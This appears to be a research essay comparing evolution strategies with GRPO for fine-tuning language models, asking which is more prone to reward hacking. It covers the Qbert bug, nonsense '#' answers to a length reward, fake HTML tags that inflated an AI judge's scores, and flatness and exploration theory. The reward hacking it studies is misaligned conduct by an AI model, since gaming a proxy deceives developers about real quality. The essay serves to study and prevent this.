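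The evolutionary method began with a set of plans from an unmodified language model. It then repeatedly picked two high-scoring plans, had a language model combine and alter them, and kept the best plans found so far. The reinforcement learning method was a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. A simpler comparison method, best-of-N, just sampled many plans from the unmodified model. All three had the same budget of sampled plans. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found:

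| | Real regulations | Invented rules in realistic settings | Invented rules in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |

Evolutionary search did find exploits. It found fewer than reinforcement learning did in real regulations, about as many in realistic invented settings, and more in fictional ones. The plans differed more in quality. For real regulations, an AI judge rated the feasibility of the evolved plans 1.9 out of 4 and that of the reinforcement learning plans 2.8. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower rating to evolved plans that relied on made-up details.

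Evolution explains only part of this result. Best-of-N sampling, which involves no evolution, found nearly the same share of loopholes in two of the three groups, so many of these exploits were already among the plans the unmodified model tended to write. The experiment shows that using an evolutionary method does not by itself make selecting for a high score safe. But it added no noise to the weights, so it does not test the way ES changes a model.

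### Evolution strategies against learned reward models

The closest evidence would come from ES training on a reward that a language model can plausibly fool, such as the score from a reward model. Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models this way in *ESSA*. They first fine-tuned a small LoRA add-on with example responses, then tuned a few thousand numbers that control the strength of different parts of the add-on. For the second step they used CMA-ES, a form of ES that adjusts the size and shape of its noise as it goes. They compared the results with GRPO applied to the whole add-on.

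In one experiment, they trained an 8-billion-weight model to be a better assistant. Both methods raised the score from the reward model, and the researchers measured several other changes:

| | Before reward training | ESSA | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in response length | – | 19% | 15% |
| Entropy (how spread out the token probabilities are) | 0.642 | 0.735 | 1.973 |
| Share of word pairs that are distinct | 0.201 | 0.613 | 0.733 |
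| Relative change in the add-on's weights | – | 2.403 | 4.233 |

Longer responses are a possible sign of hacking, because reward models often favor length regardless of quality. ESSA did no better than GRPO on this measure. But the extra length could be useful content, and the table doesn't show whether it was. Repetition fell under both methods, so neither seems to have increased its reward by repeating phrases. The large rise in entropy under GRPO could mean more varied answers or noisier ones.

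A second experiment used a different reward model to train for helpfulness and safety, and ESSA reached a higher reward than GRPO. Korotyshova and colleagues then used GPT-4o, which was not used in training, to compare responses from the two models. The ESSA model won 12% of the comparisons, the GRPO model won 12%, and the remaining 76% were ties.

ESSA's higher reward therefore brought no visible gain in quality over GRPO. This could reflect mild reward hacking or a real improvement too small for the judge to notice, which is quite possible when three in four comparisons end in a tie. Neither experiment measured hacking directly, which would involve tracking an independent judgment of quality during training and checking whether it started to fall as the proxy reward kept rising.

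*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) provides even less evidence on this point. Its method, EGGROLL, makes ES much faster by using noise with a simple structure, so that one graphics processor can test many perturbed models at once. On the Countdown puzzle, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and training time. EGGROLL also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 7% to 33%.

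These experiments did not measure reward hacking either, and there was little opportunity for it because the reward was the accuracy of the answers. They do show that ES can optimize a reward effectively in a large model, which makes it harder to assume that ES is too weak to exploit a faulty one. However, a method can be good at improving a model's mathematics and still be unlikely to find a particular exploit.

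### From Qbert to language models

The Qbert case rules out the idea that ES is immune to reward hacking. It does not contradict the conciseness result, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Qbert | Conciseness task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random weights | a trained language model |
| Number of weights | 1.7 million | about 7 billion |
| Models scored per iteration | 798 | 30 |
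| Reward for the exploit | about 60 times the best run without it | no more than a correct short answer |
| Comparison with a policy-gradient method | none | GRPO |

Unlike a random network learning to play Qbert, a trained language model already answers simple questions sensibly, so fine-tuning starts with good behavior to preserve. If ES adds only small noise to the weights, most of the perturbed models will presumably behave much like the original, and an unusual exploit may never appear among them. ES could therefore lead to reward hacking less often in language models than in Atari games, and perhaps less often than GRPO does.

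The Qbert bug gave so many points that any copy of the network that triggered it would almost certainly rank first. Neither the conciseness task nor the mathematics problems offered such a large reward for an exploit. The low rate of hacking seen so far could therefore be due as much to the rewards researchers chose as to the method. The learned reward models in the ESSA experiments are more realistic in this respect, but the researchers did not check for exploits closely enough to say whether ES had found any.

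## Whether noise in the weights steers training away from hacked solutions

Qiu and colleagues explain their result by the fragility of exploits. ES scores noisy copies of a model, so a solution does well only if the models around it also do well. In their view a hacked solution usually has poor neighbors, which puts ES off it, while GRPO optimizes a single model. Spelled out, the argument runs:

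1. ES climbs the smoothed objective J_σ(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)], the average reward over noisy copies of the model, and not the reward R(θ) of the model itself.
2. Exploits are sharper than honest solutions, meaning that small changes to the weights cost them more reward.
3. The noise is large enough for this difference to matter, and the exploit does not pay so well that it wins anyway.
4. Exploits therefore have a lower smoothed reward than honest solutions, and ES avoids them.

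In their introduction, Qiu and colleagues give this as the main reason that ES did not hack. In the closing discussion, however, they present the idea that weight noise smooths out a jagged reward as a hypothesis, and write that direct evidence for it is still missing.

### How averaging over noise penalizes a sharp peak

If the noise is small, the reward of a noisy copy is approximately

R(θ + σε) ≈ R(θ) + σ(g·ε) + (σ²/2)εᵀHε.

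Here g is the gradient, which lists the slope of the reward in each weight, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the reward curves. Now average over the noise. Each entry of ε is positive as often as negative, so the slope term averages to zero. In the curvature term, the product of two different entries also averages to zero, while the square of any entry averages to 1. Only the diagonal of H survives, and the sum of the diagonal is the trace:

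J_σ(θ) ≈ R(θ) + (σ²/2) tr H(θ).

At a peak the reward curves downward, so the trace is negative and the extra term penalizes sharper peaks more. The penalty is proportional to σ², so halving σ cuts it to a quarter. As σ goes to 0, the penalty vanishes and ES optimizes the reward alone.

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a close relative of ES that tries each noise vector in both directions. The smallest version of its example problem has two weights, y and z, whose product should be 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both solve it exactly. The trace is y² + z², which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second, so noise raises the loss far more for the second pair. In a larger version of the problem, ordinary gradient descent left the trace almost unchanged, while the noisy method steadily lowered it. With vanishingly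 small noise, the method behaved like gradient descent.

The conciseness task poses this kind of choice between tied solutions, and in a tie even a small penalty on sharpness can be decisive.

The penalty has less influence than the formula might suggest, though, because ES follows the slope of J_σ, not its height. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that smoothing adds (σ²/2) times the gradient of the trace to the ordinary gradient. On a hill with the same curvature everywhere, this added term is zero because noise lowers every point by the same amount, which leaves the uphill direction unchanged. Noise therefore changes the course of training only where the curvature varies.

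The derivation also needs a reward that varies smoothly with the weights, and in the conciseness runs it does not. With greedy decoding, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every chosen token the same, so the reward stays constant until a token changes, and then it jumps. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the smoothed objective is smooth even when the reward is discontinuous. So the formula with the trace is only a guide here, but J_σ still favors regions where many nearby models score well.

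### Two hills

A hill with a simple shape allows an exact calculation. Let the reward at distance r from the top be h·exp(−r²/2w²), where h is the height and w the width. Averaging over the noise multiplies the height by w/√(w² + σ²) for each direction in which the reward changes. With d such directions, the smoothed peak is

h(w²/(w² + σ²))^(d/2).

Take d = 10, an exploit with height 1.0 and width 2σ, and an honest hill with height 0.9 and width 10σ. The exploit keeps (4/5)⁵, or about 0.33. The honest hill keeps 0.9 × (100/101)⁵, or about 0.86, and wins. But if the exploit is also 10σ wide, it keeps 0.95 and beats the honest hill. The next table leaves the three hills as they are and turns the noise down:

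| Noise scale | Narrow exploit | Honest hill | Wide exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| σ/2 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| σ/4 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| none | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In this example, ES favors the narrow exploit when the noise is cut to a quarter of its original level. It also favors the exploit at full noise if the exploit's reward peak is higher than about 2.6. The Qbert bug yielded about 60 times the score of the best run without it, so ES could have favored the bug even if smoothing worked as described.

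The result depends heavily on the number of relevant directions, which is unknown for language models. With 100 directions instead of 10, the honest hill keeps 0.55 and the narrow exploit keeps almost nothing. The trace formula can't replace the exact calculation, because it is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the width of the hill. For the narrow exploit, it gives −0.25 instead of 0.33.

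Real training also differs from this picture because ES climbs from the base model and may stop on the first hill it reaches, rather than comparing all the hills and choosing the best. The hills may not be separate either, since Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between the ES and GRPO solutions to their tasks.

### Whether ES ends up in flatter places

The classic evidence comes from *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017). Many researchers had described ES as a kind of finite-difference method, which estimates the slope of the reward by trying tiny changes to the weights. Lehman and colleagues set out to show that ES with larger noise behaves differently.

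The first experiments used artificial landscapes with only two weights. In one, the reward rose along a narrowing path. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped partway because too many of its noisy copies landed off the path, while the finite-difference method followed the path to its end. If exploits lie at the end of narrow paths, noise would keep ES from reaching them in the same way.

Results on other landscapes were less reassuring. One had a ring of high reward around a hole with no reward, and ES with σ = 0.16 settled in the middle of the hole. The perturbed copies scored well on average, but the unperturbed model, which a developer would use, got no reward. In another, a gap with zero reward separated the starting point from a better region. ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap, while the finite-difference method got stuck. Noise can therefore lead training to an exploit that a method following the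 local slope would never reach.

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid robot rewarded for a fast, energy-efficient gait. Lehman and colleagues trained a network with about 167,000 weights in three ways: ES with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm, and the policy-gradient method TRPO. For each method, they took ten independently trained models that walked competently, with rewards of about 6,000. They then made 1,000 copies of each model with noise added to the weights, again with σ = 0.02, and ran each copy 100 times. The robustness score was the median reward of the copies divided by the reward of the original.

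The ES models were significantly more robust than those trained with TRPO or the genetic algorithm (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm is a useful control because it also adds random noise to the weights but can keep a good candidate even if its neighbors are bad. It needed noise about nine times smaller than ES did to train at all. TRPO models were more robust than those from the genetic algorithm even though TRPO adds no noise to the weights, so training can also reach flat solutions without weight noise.

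This is good evidence that, among solutions with equal reward, ES finds flatter ones. It is not evidence about exploits, since all the models had learned to walk. The network was also about 40,000 times smaller than the one in the conciseness task, and the noise on each weight was at least 13 times larger.

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) replied in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that pictures of ES with only two weights are misleading. In a space with many dimensions, random noise vectors all have almost the same length, so the noisy copies of the model lie in a thin shell around it. They proved that ES and a finite-difference method using the same noise become equivalent as the number of weights grows. Whether their shared direction matches the true gradient depends on how small the noise is compared with the scale on which the reward changes. Raisbeck and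 colleagues thought it unlikely that ES would train well with noise large enough to make the two differ.

The noise in the conciseness runs is small for each weight, but it adds up over 7 billion weights. At σ = 0.001, the noise vector has a length of about 84. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, the EGGROLL paper, proves that ES reduces to following the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and the conciseness runs used noise 40 to 125 times larger. The theorem describes what happens as models grow and does not set a threshold for any particular model, so this comparison is only a hint that the runs did more than follow the gradient.

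In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, including Qiu, (2026) directly measured how weight noise affects reward. They trained the same Qwen model with σ = 0.001 on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles. At several points in training, they made 300 noisy copies at each of a range of noise scales and scored them on all 800 training problems. Noise barely changed the base model's average reward, but it clearly lowered the reward after 100 iterations of training and lowered it more after 500. On Sudoku, the copies at σ = 0.001 ended up several standard deviations below the unperturbed model. For much of the training, all 30 copies in an iteration were worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving.

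So the smoothed objective and the plain reward differ at the noise scale that Qiu and colleagues used, and ES still trains well there, contrary to what Raisbeck and colleagues expected. But other parts of the result are evidence against the smoothing argument. Noise in the weights did not stop ES from reaching sharp solutions, where that same noise lowers the reward a lot. These were honest solutions, since high reward on these puzzles presumably reflects solving them.

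Dailey and colleagues also found that noise vectors that did relatively well at a large noise scale tended to do so at a small one. Their explanation is that all the noise vectors are about equally long, so curvature that is the same in every direction lowers every copy's reward by about the same amount. The z-scores remove that shared loss, leaving mostly the slope. A big drop in the copies' average reward therefore does not show that ES is heading somewhere different from a method that follows the gradient.

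Ordinary gradient descent can also find flat solutions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, to classify text. Both their noisy method and gradient descent lowered the trace of the Hessian during training, and in most cases gradient descent lowered it further. They trained on labeled examples rather than a reward, but their finding is still a reason not to assume that the humanoid result carries over to language models.

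### Whether exploits are sharper than honest solutions

The best argument that weight noise steers training away from hacked solutions comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who studied policy-gradient training rather than ES. Their theory links sharp peaks to inaccurate rewards. When a model is on a flat peak, small changes to its weights barely change its proxy reward. Under some assumptions, such a model also rarely gives two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, any such pair reflects an error in the proxy.

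They turn the last step into a bound. Suppose that two responses within a distance δ of each other can differ in true reward by at most Lδ, and that the model produces pairs this close whose proxy rewards differ by more than K with probability P. If K is larger than Lδ, the proxy's excess error in predicting which response people prefer is at least

2(s(K) − s(Lδ))²P,

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With K = 3, Lδ = 1 and P = 0.2, that comes to about 0.02. The bound works in one direction only. Sharpness implies error, but a proxy can be badly wrong without being sharp anywhere.

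The conciseness task is an example of this. The answers "7" and "9" to the question about days in a week differ by one character, but only "7" is correct, so the true reward changes abruptly between them. The length reward gives both full marks. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a gradually changing true reward is open to challenge for reasoning tasks, and that their proof covers continuous actions, not text.

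Their experiments are more persuasive than the theory. They trained a model with half a billion weights on grade-school math, and a second small language model, which saw the correct answer, judged each response on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a safeguard, the judge's scores rose sharply, while the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to raise its scores by adding superfluous brackets and made-up HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began.

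They then used gradient regularization, which penalizes the length of the gradient during training and so pushes the model toward flatter regions. They tuned the strength of this penalty and that of the KL penalty separately. The first four rows of the table show accuracy on test questions. The last row shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses.

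| Task, reward and model size | No safeguard | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AI judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, AI judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| General assistant, reward model, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

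The larger model rewarded by an AI judge answered 37.5% of the questions correctly before training, and training without a safeguard nearly destroyed its ability to answer correctly. Gradient regularization did best in every row, and its lead over the next-best method was largest where a small AI judge gave the reward. Where a fixed rule gave the reward, which left less room for hacking, gradient regularization beat training without a safeguard by only about 3 to 4 points.

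The rise in the gradient norm is ambiguous evidence that exploits are sharp, because the norm also rises when the model learns quickly. In a separate experiment on summarizing posts, it spiked at the start of each stage of training, just when the reward was rising quickly. Ackermann and colleagues also measured sharpness more directly in that experiment, by adding random noise to the weights 32 times and recording the largest drop in reward. This measure, the gradient norm and the reward model's error all fell together. In at least one run on one task, then, the link between flat regions and accurate rewards holds for random noise in the weights, which is the sort of noise that ES uses.

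Ackermann and colleagues do not rule out that a proxy could have regions that are flat but wrong. With such a proxy, they write, gradient regularization could cause reward hacking, and watching the gradient could mislead the developer. They did not see this happen and know of no proxy with the problem. If ES does protect against hacking by seeking flat regions, it has the same weakness. The benefit would also not be unique to ES, since anyone can add gradient regularization to GRPO.

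### Objections on LessWrong

A commenter on *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* objected that ES is "literally just estimating" the gradient of the expected reward and then following it. Policy-gradient methods estimate the same gradient, so it would be surprising if the two methods differed in something as high-level as reward hacking.

The reply was that ES ends up in wider basins, because noise that is too large will rarely land in a very narrow one. The same reply also included an objection to this argument. If 1 of 1,000 noisy copies lands on an exploit worth 100 while the rest earn 1, the update moves the weights most strongly toward that copy, which makes the exploit easier to hit the next time.

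The objector later conceded in part, agreeing that ES estimates the plain gradient only when the noise is very small and otherwise climbs a smoothed objective, which could well favor wider basins. The case for smoothing is stronger in the conciseness task, because the ES runs used greedy decoding. A greedy model's reward is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its plain gradient is nearly always zero and ES would have nothing to follow without noise of some size. GRPO samples its tokens, so its expected reward changes smoothly with the weights and has a useful gradient. As Qiu and colleagues note, GRPO also does some smoothing, but it averages over sampled responses rather than weights.

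The objector also doubted that hacked solutions would share a simple geometric property such as sensitivity to noise, and that doubt remains. People recognize reward hacking because they know what the developer wanted, but nothing in the model or the reward function distinguishes hacked solutions in kind from others that score well. The defender's plot of reward against KL divergence shows that ES reaches different solutions, but not that sharpness is the reason. The objector suggested measuring the reward around hacked solutions, which no one seems to have done for the conciseness models.

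Older cases suggest that the answer depends on the exploit. For Karl Sims's falling creatures, the exploit was probably the flatter solution, since a tall body will still fall over after almost any small change to its design. A string of brackets that confuses one judge could be much more sensitive to small changes.

### Whether a very short answer is sharp or flat

There is a good argument that answering every question with "#" is a flat solution. The model doesn't need to understand the question, recall a fact or do any arithmetic, so noise that damages those abilities doesn't lower its reward. The same noise could lower the reward of a model that has to recall a fact to answer "Paris".

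Under the length reward, however, that difference disappears. If noise changes "Paris" to "Tokyo", the reward stays the same. The honest model and the hacked one both lose reward only when a noisy copy writes sentences instead of stopping early, so the sharpness of each depends on how firmly it has learned to stop.

With greedy decoding, how well the choice of token withstands noise in the weights depends on the gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens. Suppose the noise shifts this gap by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the gap is 0.5s, about 31% of the noisy copies will choose a different token. If it is 3s, about 0.1% will. The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so it is 0.4 when they are 60% and 40%, and 4.6 when they are 99% and 1%. A policy-gradient method keeps making a rewarded response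 more probable, so an exploit that noise easily disrupts at first may withstand it later in training.

The best counterargument is that the base model hardly ever writes strings of symbols, so training has to overturn a strong habit to make it write "#". Noise might disrupt the changes that do this more easily than it disrupts a mild preference for brevity. This is a plausible guess about one model, but confirming or refuting it would require a measurement.

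The scores from the conciseness experiment give a rough idea of how fragile the exploit would have to be for noise to steer ES away from it. The best ES models missed the target length by 162 characters on average, while a model that always answered "#" would miss by about 2. The smoothed objective would rank the "#" model below the ES models only if noise added about 160 characters to its average miss. If every noisy copy that stopped answering "#" wrote 400 characters instead, about 40% of the copies would have to stop. If fewer did, the "#" model would score better than the ES models even on the smoothed objective, and something else would have to explain why ES did not produce it. The comparison is loose because the 162 comes from sampled answers to the test questions, not from noisy copies on the training questions.

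## Whether evolution strategies are less likely to find an exploit

If noise in the weights did not steer ES away from answering "#", ES may never have come across that answer. Finding an exploit is a separate step from preferring it, and smoothing affects only the preference. Qiu and colleagues also give a reason to expect ES to find fewer exploits.

### Noise in the tokens and noise in the weights

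GRPO makes a random choice at every token, whereas ES adds random noise once, to the weights. Qiu and colleagues argue that making so many random choices raises the chance of sampling "a single hacking action", such as a nonsense symbol.

The argument is most convincing when one token anywhere in a response is enough to trigger the exploit. In the earlier example, a bug adds 50 points for a "#". If the symbol has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at every position, a response of 200 tokens contains it about 2% of the time. With 30 responses to each of two questions, GRPO would hit the bug about once per iteration.

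The conciseness exploit is harder to find. A "#" in the middle of a long answer does not raise the reward, so the model has to write the symbol and then stop. The higher reward comes from stopping, and a model that wrote "The" and stopped would score almost as well.

### A rare exploit under GRPO

Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is an exploit. If every iteration covers both training questions, a GRPO run in the conciseness experiment samples 30 × 2 × 1,000 = 60,000 responses. The exploit should appear about six times, and the chance that it never appears is 0.25%.

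GRPO makes the exploit's own tokens more probable each time. If each appearance raises the exploit's probability by 20%, six appearances take it only from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. But the appearances also become more frequent. The average wait for the first is 167 iterations, for the second 139, for the third 116, and so on. All these waits together add up to about 1,000 iterations, after which the exploit dominates. The total depends heavily on the assumed rise:

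| Rise in probability per appearance | Average time until the exploit takes over |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,800 iterations |
| 20% | 1,000 iterations |
| 50% | 500 iterations |

With a 20% rise, the exploit would take over within 1,000 iterations in about half of runs. That would fit the report that GRPO only sometimes led to reward hacking.

However, this calculation leaves out correct short answers, which get the same reward as nonsense strings and are probably more common at the start, so they should become dominant first. Once nearly every response is short, a nonsense string no longer scores above its group's average, and GRPO stops reinforcing it. Rare sampling alone therefore doesn't fully explain the hacked runs. Another possible cause is that GRPO lowers the probability of tokens in long responses, which raises the probability of other tokens, including some it never sampled.

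### The same exploit under ES

An ES run also scores 60,000 responses, two from each of 30,000 perturbed models. With greedy decoding, the exploit appears only if the noise makes it a model's most probable answer. Suppose the unperturbed model gives its usual first token a probability of 90% and "#" a probability of 0.01%, and always stops after "#". The gap to overcome is ln(0.90/0.0001), or 9.1. As before, let s be the standard deviation of the shift that the noise causes in this gap:

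| s | Chance that a perturbed model answers "#" | Expected number among 30,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically zero | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0003% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 36 |

Depending on s, ES could never encounter the exploit, or could encounter it more often than GRPO does. Nobody seems to have measured s for the conciseness runs. Dailey and colleagues found that noise of a similar size barely changed the base model's average reward on puzzles, so s may be small at the start of training.

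Greedy decoding offers more protection when the exploit can take many forms. Suppose a thousand symbols equally share the probability of 1 in 10,000. GRPO still samples about six nonsense answers, but under ES each symbol now has to overcome a gap of 16. At s = 3, the expected number of models that answer with a symbol falls from 36 to between 1 and 2. If the perturbed models sampled their responses instead of decoding greedily, ES would probably encounter rare exploits about as often as GRPO.

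After ES finds a high-reward exploit, the update scales each noise vector by 1/N, but this does not by itself prevent ES from learning the exploit. In the extreme case where one of 30 models finds the exploit and the rest tie, the update moves the weights about 9% of the way toward that model. Its noise closed a gap of at least 9.1, so 9% of that noise closes about 0.8, which makes "#" roughly 2.3 times as probable. This is a larger increase than the 20% assumed for GRPO.

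Averaging over prompts can dilute an exploit's credit much more. ES ranks models by their average reward, so an exploit that works on one of two questions still contributes half of the score. But Dailey and colleagues scored each model on 800 puzzles, so an exploit that worked on only one would raise the success rate by 0.125 percentage points, which ordinary differences between the models could easily hide. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the exploit's z-score would stay high however many other prompts there were.

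### Moving toward an exploit without producing it

The calculation for ES treats the exploit as all or nothing, but many exploits raise the reward gradually, such as padding an answer for a judge that favors length. In such cases, ES can move toward the exploit before any perturbed model has fully adopted it.

Dailey and colleagues found that ES can keep improving a model even when every perturbed copy does worse than the model itself. In their Sudoku runs, noise scales of 0.0001 and 0.00025 produced some better copies, but training was slower than at 0.001. They also tried following only the best of the 30 noise vectors, scaled down to the size of a normal update, and this did worse than the usual average.

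They explain this by splitting each noise vector into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. In a simple model with a constant slope, the expected step along the gradient after averaging is α for any population size N, while the step at right angles shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 7 billion weights and 30 noise vectors, the step at right angles is still about 15,000 times larger than the step along the gradient, but it apparently does little harm.

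When the reward changes gradually, all 30 scores help ES determine how to update the model, and it has no special difficulty finding the exploit. The length reward in the conciseness task is gradual because each character removed from a long answer raises the reward, but it doesn't favor "#" over "8", since both are the same length.

### What weight noise explores well

Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) argue in *Exploring Parameter Space in Reinforcement Learning* that adding noise to each action makes a robot repeat roughly the same movement with some trembling, while adding noise to the controller's parameters at the start of an attempt makes the robot try a different strategy and stick to it. They also point out that action noise can produce actions that the controller could never produce on its own. Similarly, GRPO can sample a response that no nearby model would favor, whereas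 ES scores only the greedy responses of nearby models.

*Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea by adding weight noise to ordinary reinforcement learning methods. One task was a chain of positions with a reward of 0.001 near the start and 1 at the far right end. Agents with weight noise found the large reward on much longer chains than agents with action noise did. An agent that chooses each move by coin flip goes right 20 times in a row about once in a million tries, while an agent whose weights make it always go right succeeds every time.

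In another task, a simulated two-legged runner learned to flip onto its back and wiggle forward. It kept moving this way when trained with action noise, but soon found a better gait with weight noise. This is encouraging only because the better gait also earned more reward. If the odd gait had earned more, the same wider search could have led training to it, much as ES found the Qbert bug. Weight noise does not guarantee good exploration either, since it failed to solve Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

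Plappert and colleagues caution that the chain is easy for weight noise because the best action is the same everywhere. They expect weight noise to do less well when the best action depends on the situation. For language models, this suggests that weight noise finds global exploits, such as answering every question with "#", more easily than local ones, which require a different trick for each prompt. A single change to the weights can produce a global exploit on all prompts at once, and ES then gives it full credit. A local exploit gets less credit when rewards are averaged over prompts.

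The idea that GRPO adjusts particular tokens while ES alters behavior more broadly has some indirect support. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng et al., 2026) examines the 100 largest weight changes that each method made in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. Under GRPO, all 100 were in the table that represents individual tokens. Under ES, 72 were in normalization weights, which rescale the model's internal signals for every token. However, the largest changes are not necessarily the ones that produce an exploit.

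### The length of the exploit

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derived upper limits on the number of samples that searches using parameter noise and action noise need to reach a point where the reward has almost no slope. With d parameters, an action described by p numbers and H steps per attempt, the limit grows as d² for parameter noise and as p²H⁴ for action noise. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the limit for action noise by 16 and leaves the limit for parameter noise unchanged.

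Their experiments fit this pattern. In a one-step task, recognizing handwritten digits with a network of 21,840 weights, adding noise to the actions led to faster learning than adding it to the parameters. On two simulated robots controlled by far fewer parameters, action noise worked better when attempts were short and parameter noise worked better when they were long.

The formula for parameter noise can't realistically describe language models. For 7 billion weights, d² is about 5 × 10¹⁹, yet ES trains such models with tens of thousands of responses. The effect of length is more likely to carry over. An exploit that needs three separate choices, each with a probability of 1%, appears in one response in a million, so GRPO would probably miss it in 60,000 tries unless a partial version also earned reward. ES could find it sooner if one shift in the weights made all three choices likely.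 Sampling tokens has its greatest advantage when the exploit is a single nonsense symbol.

### Broader coverage of solutions

Recent evidence complicates the claim that ES explores less. Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO on pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. They trained three models on grade-school mathematics and tested them on six tasks, and trained a fourth on harder mathematics and tested it on four. The table shows average scores in percent:

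| Model | Pass@1: base | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: base | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO scored higher with one response per question, but ES scored higher with 32. Part of the ES advantage may come from more varied guessing. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the Llama model's pass@32 was 95.5% after ES and 88.4% after GRPO, but random guessing would score almost 100%. Guessing helps less on the mathematics tests in the last row, where ES leads by less than one point.

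*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu, found a similar pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. In one comparison on three mathematics tests, a model trained with reinforcement learning failed 106 problems that the base model had solved, while the ES model failed 24. The reinforcement-learning model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time on more than a quarter of its 106 failures.

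Ba and colleagues give a theoretical reason for broader coverage. If perturbed model i gives a correct response with probability p_i, and the average of these probabilities is p̄, then one response from each of N models includes a correct one with probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᴺ.

The right-hand side is the chance that at least one of N responses succeeds when they all come from a single model with the same average success rate. For example, if one of 30 models always succeeds and the others never do, one response from each is certain to include a success, while 30 responses from the single model include one only 64% of the time. The proof does not assume that a successful response is correct, so the inequality also holds for exploits.

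Broader coverage could therefore make more exploits reachable. A developer who samples many responses from an ES model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward might select an exploit that GRPO would have made too rare to appear. But GRPO narrows the model's output, so if training starts to favor an exploit, the model may soon produce little else. Neither group counted exploits, so the size of either effect is unknown.

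### Which exploits should appear first

If these arguments hold, the order of discovery should depend on the exploit:

| Kind of exploit | Example | Method that should find it first |
|---|---|---|
| One rare token is enough | a "#" that triggers a scoring bug | GRPO |
| A different trick for each prompt | storing the expected output of each coding test | GRPO |
| One habit with many coordinated steps | an elaborate format that fools a judge on every question | ES |
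| Gradual payoff | padding answers for a judge that favors length | no clear difference |

The nonsense answers in the conciseness task belong to two of these groups. They need only a rare symbol and an early stop, which makes them easier for GRPO to find, but ES also has an advantage because the same symbol works for every question of similar length. The outcome would depend on how often weight noise of the size used in those runs makes a symbol the most probable answer.

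## Whether evolution strategies optimize less hard or more slowly

ES may have avoided the exploit because it applied too little optimization pressure (how far a training run raises the proxy reward, however many steps that takes). ES might level off at a lower reward than GRPO and never reach the point where exploits raise the reward. Or its reward might keep rising, but so slowly that it would reach the same exploit later.

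If ES levels off early, the developer loses some performance, but a longer run is no more dangerous than a short one. If ES is only slower, training for longer removes the protection.

### Two curves that look alike for 1,000 iterations

The rewards below come from two invented curves that use the conciseness task's reward scale, which has a maximum of 1. After t iterations, the reward is 0.93 − 0.28e^(−t/300) on the curve that levels off and 1 − 0.35/(1 + t/300) on the slow one.

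| Iterations | Levels off | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 200 | 0.786 | 0.790 |
| 600 | 0.892 | 0.883 |
| 1,000 | 0.920 | 0.919 |
| 2,000 | 0.930 | 0.954 |
| 5,000 | 0.930 | 0.980 |

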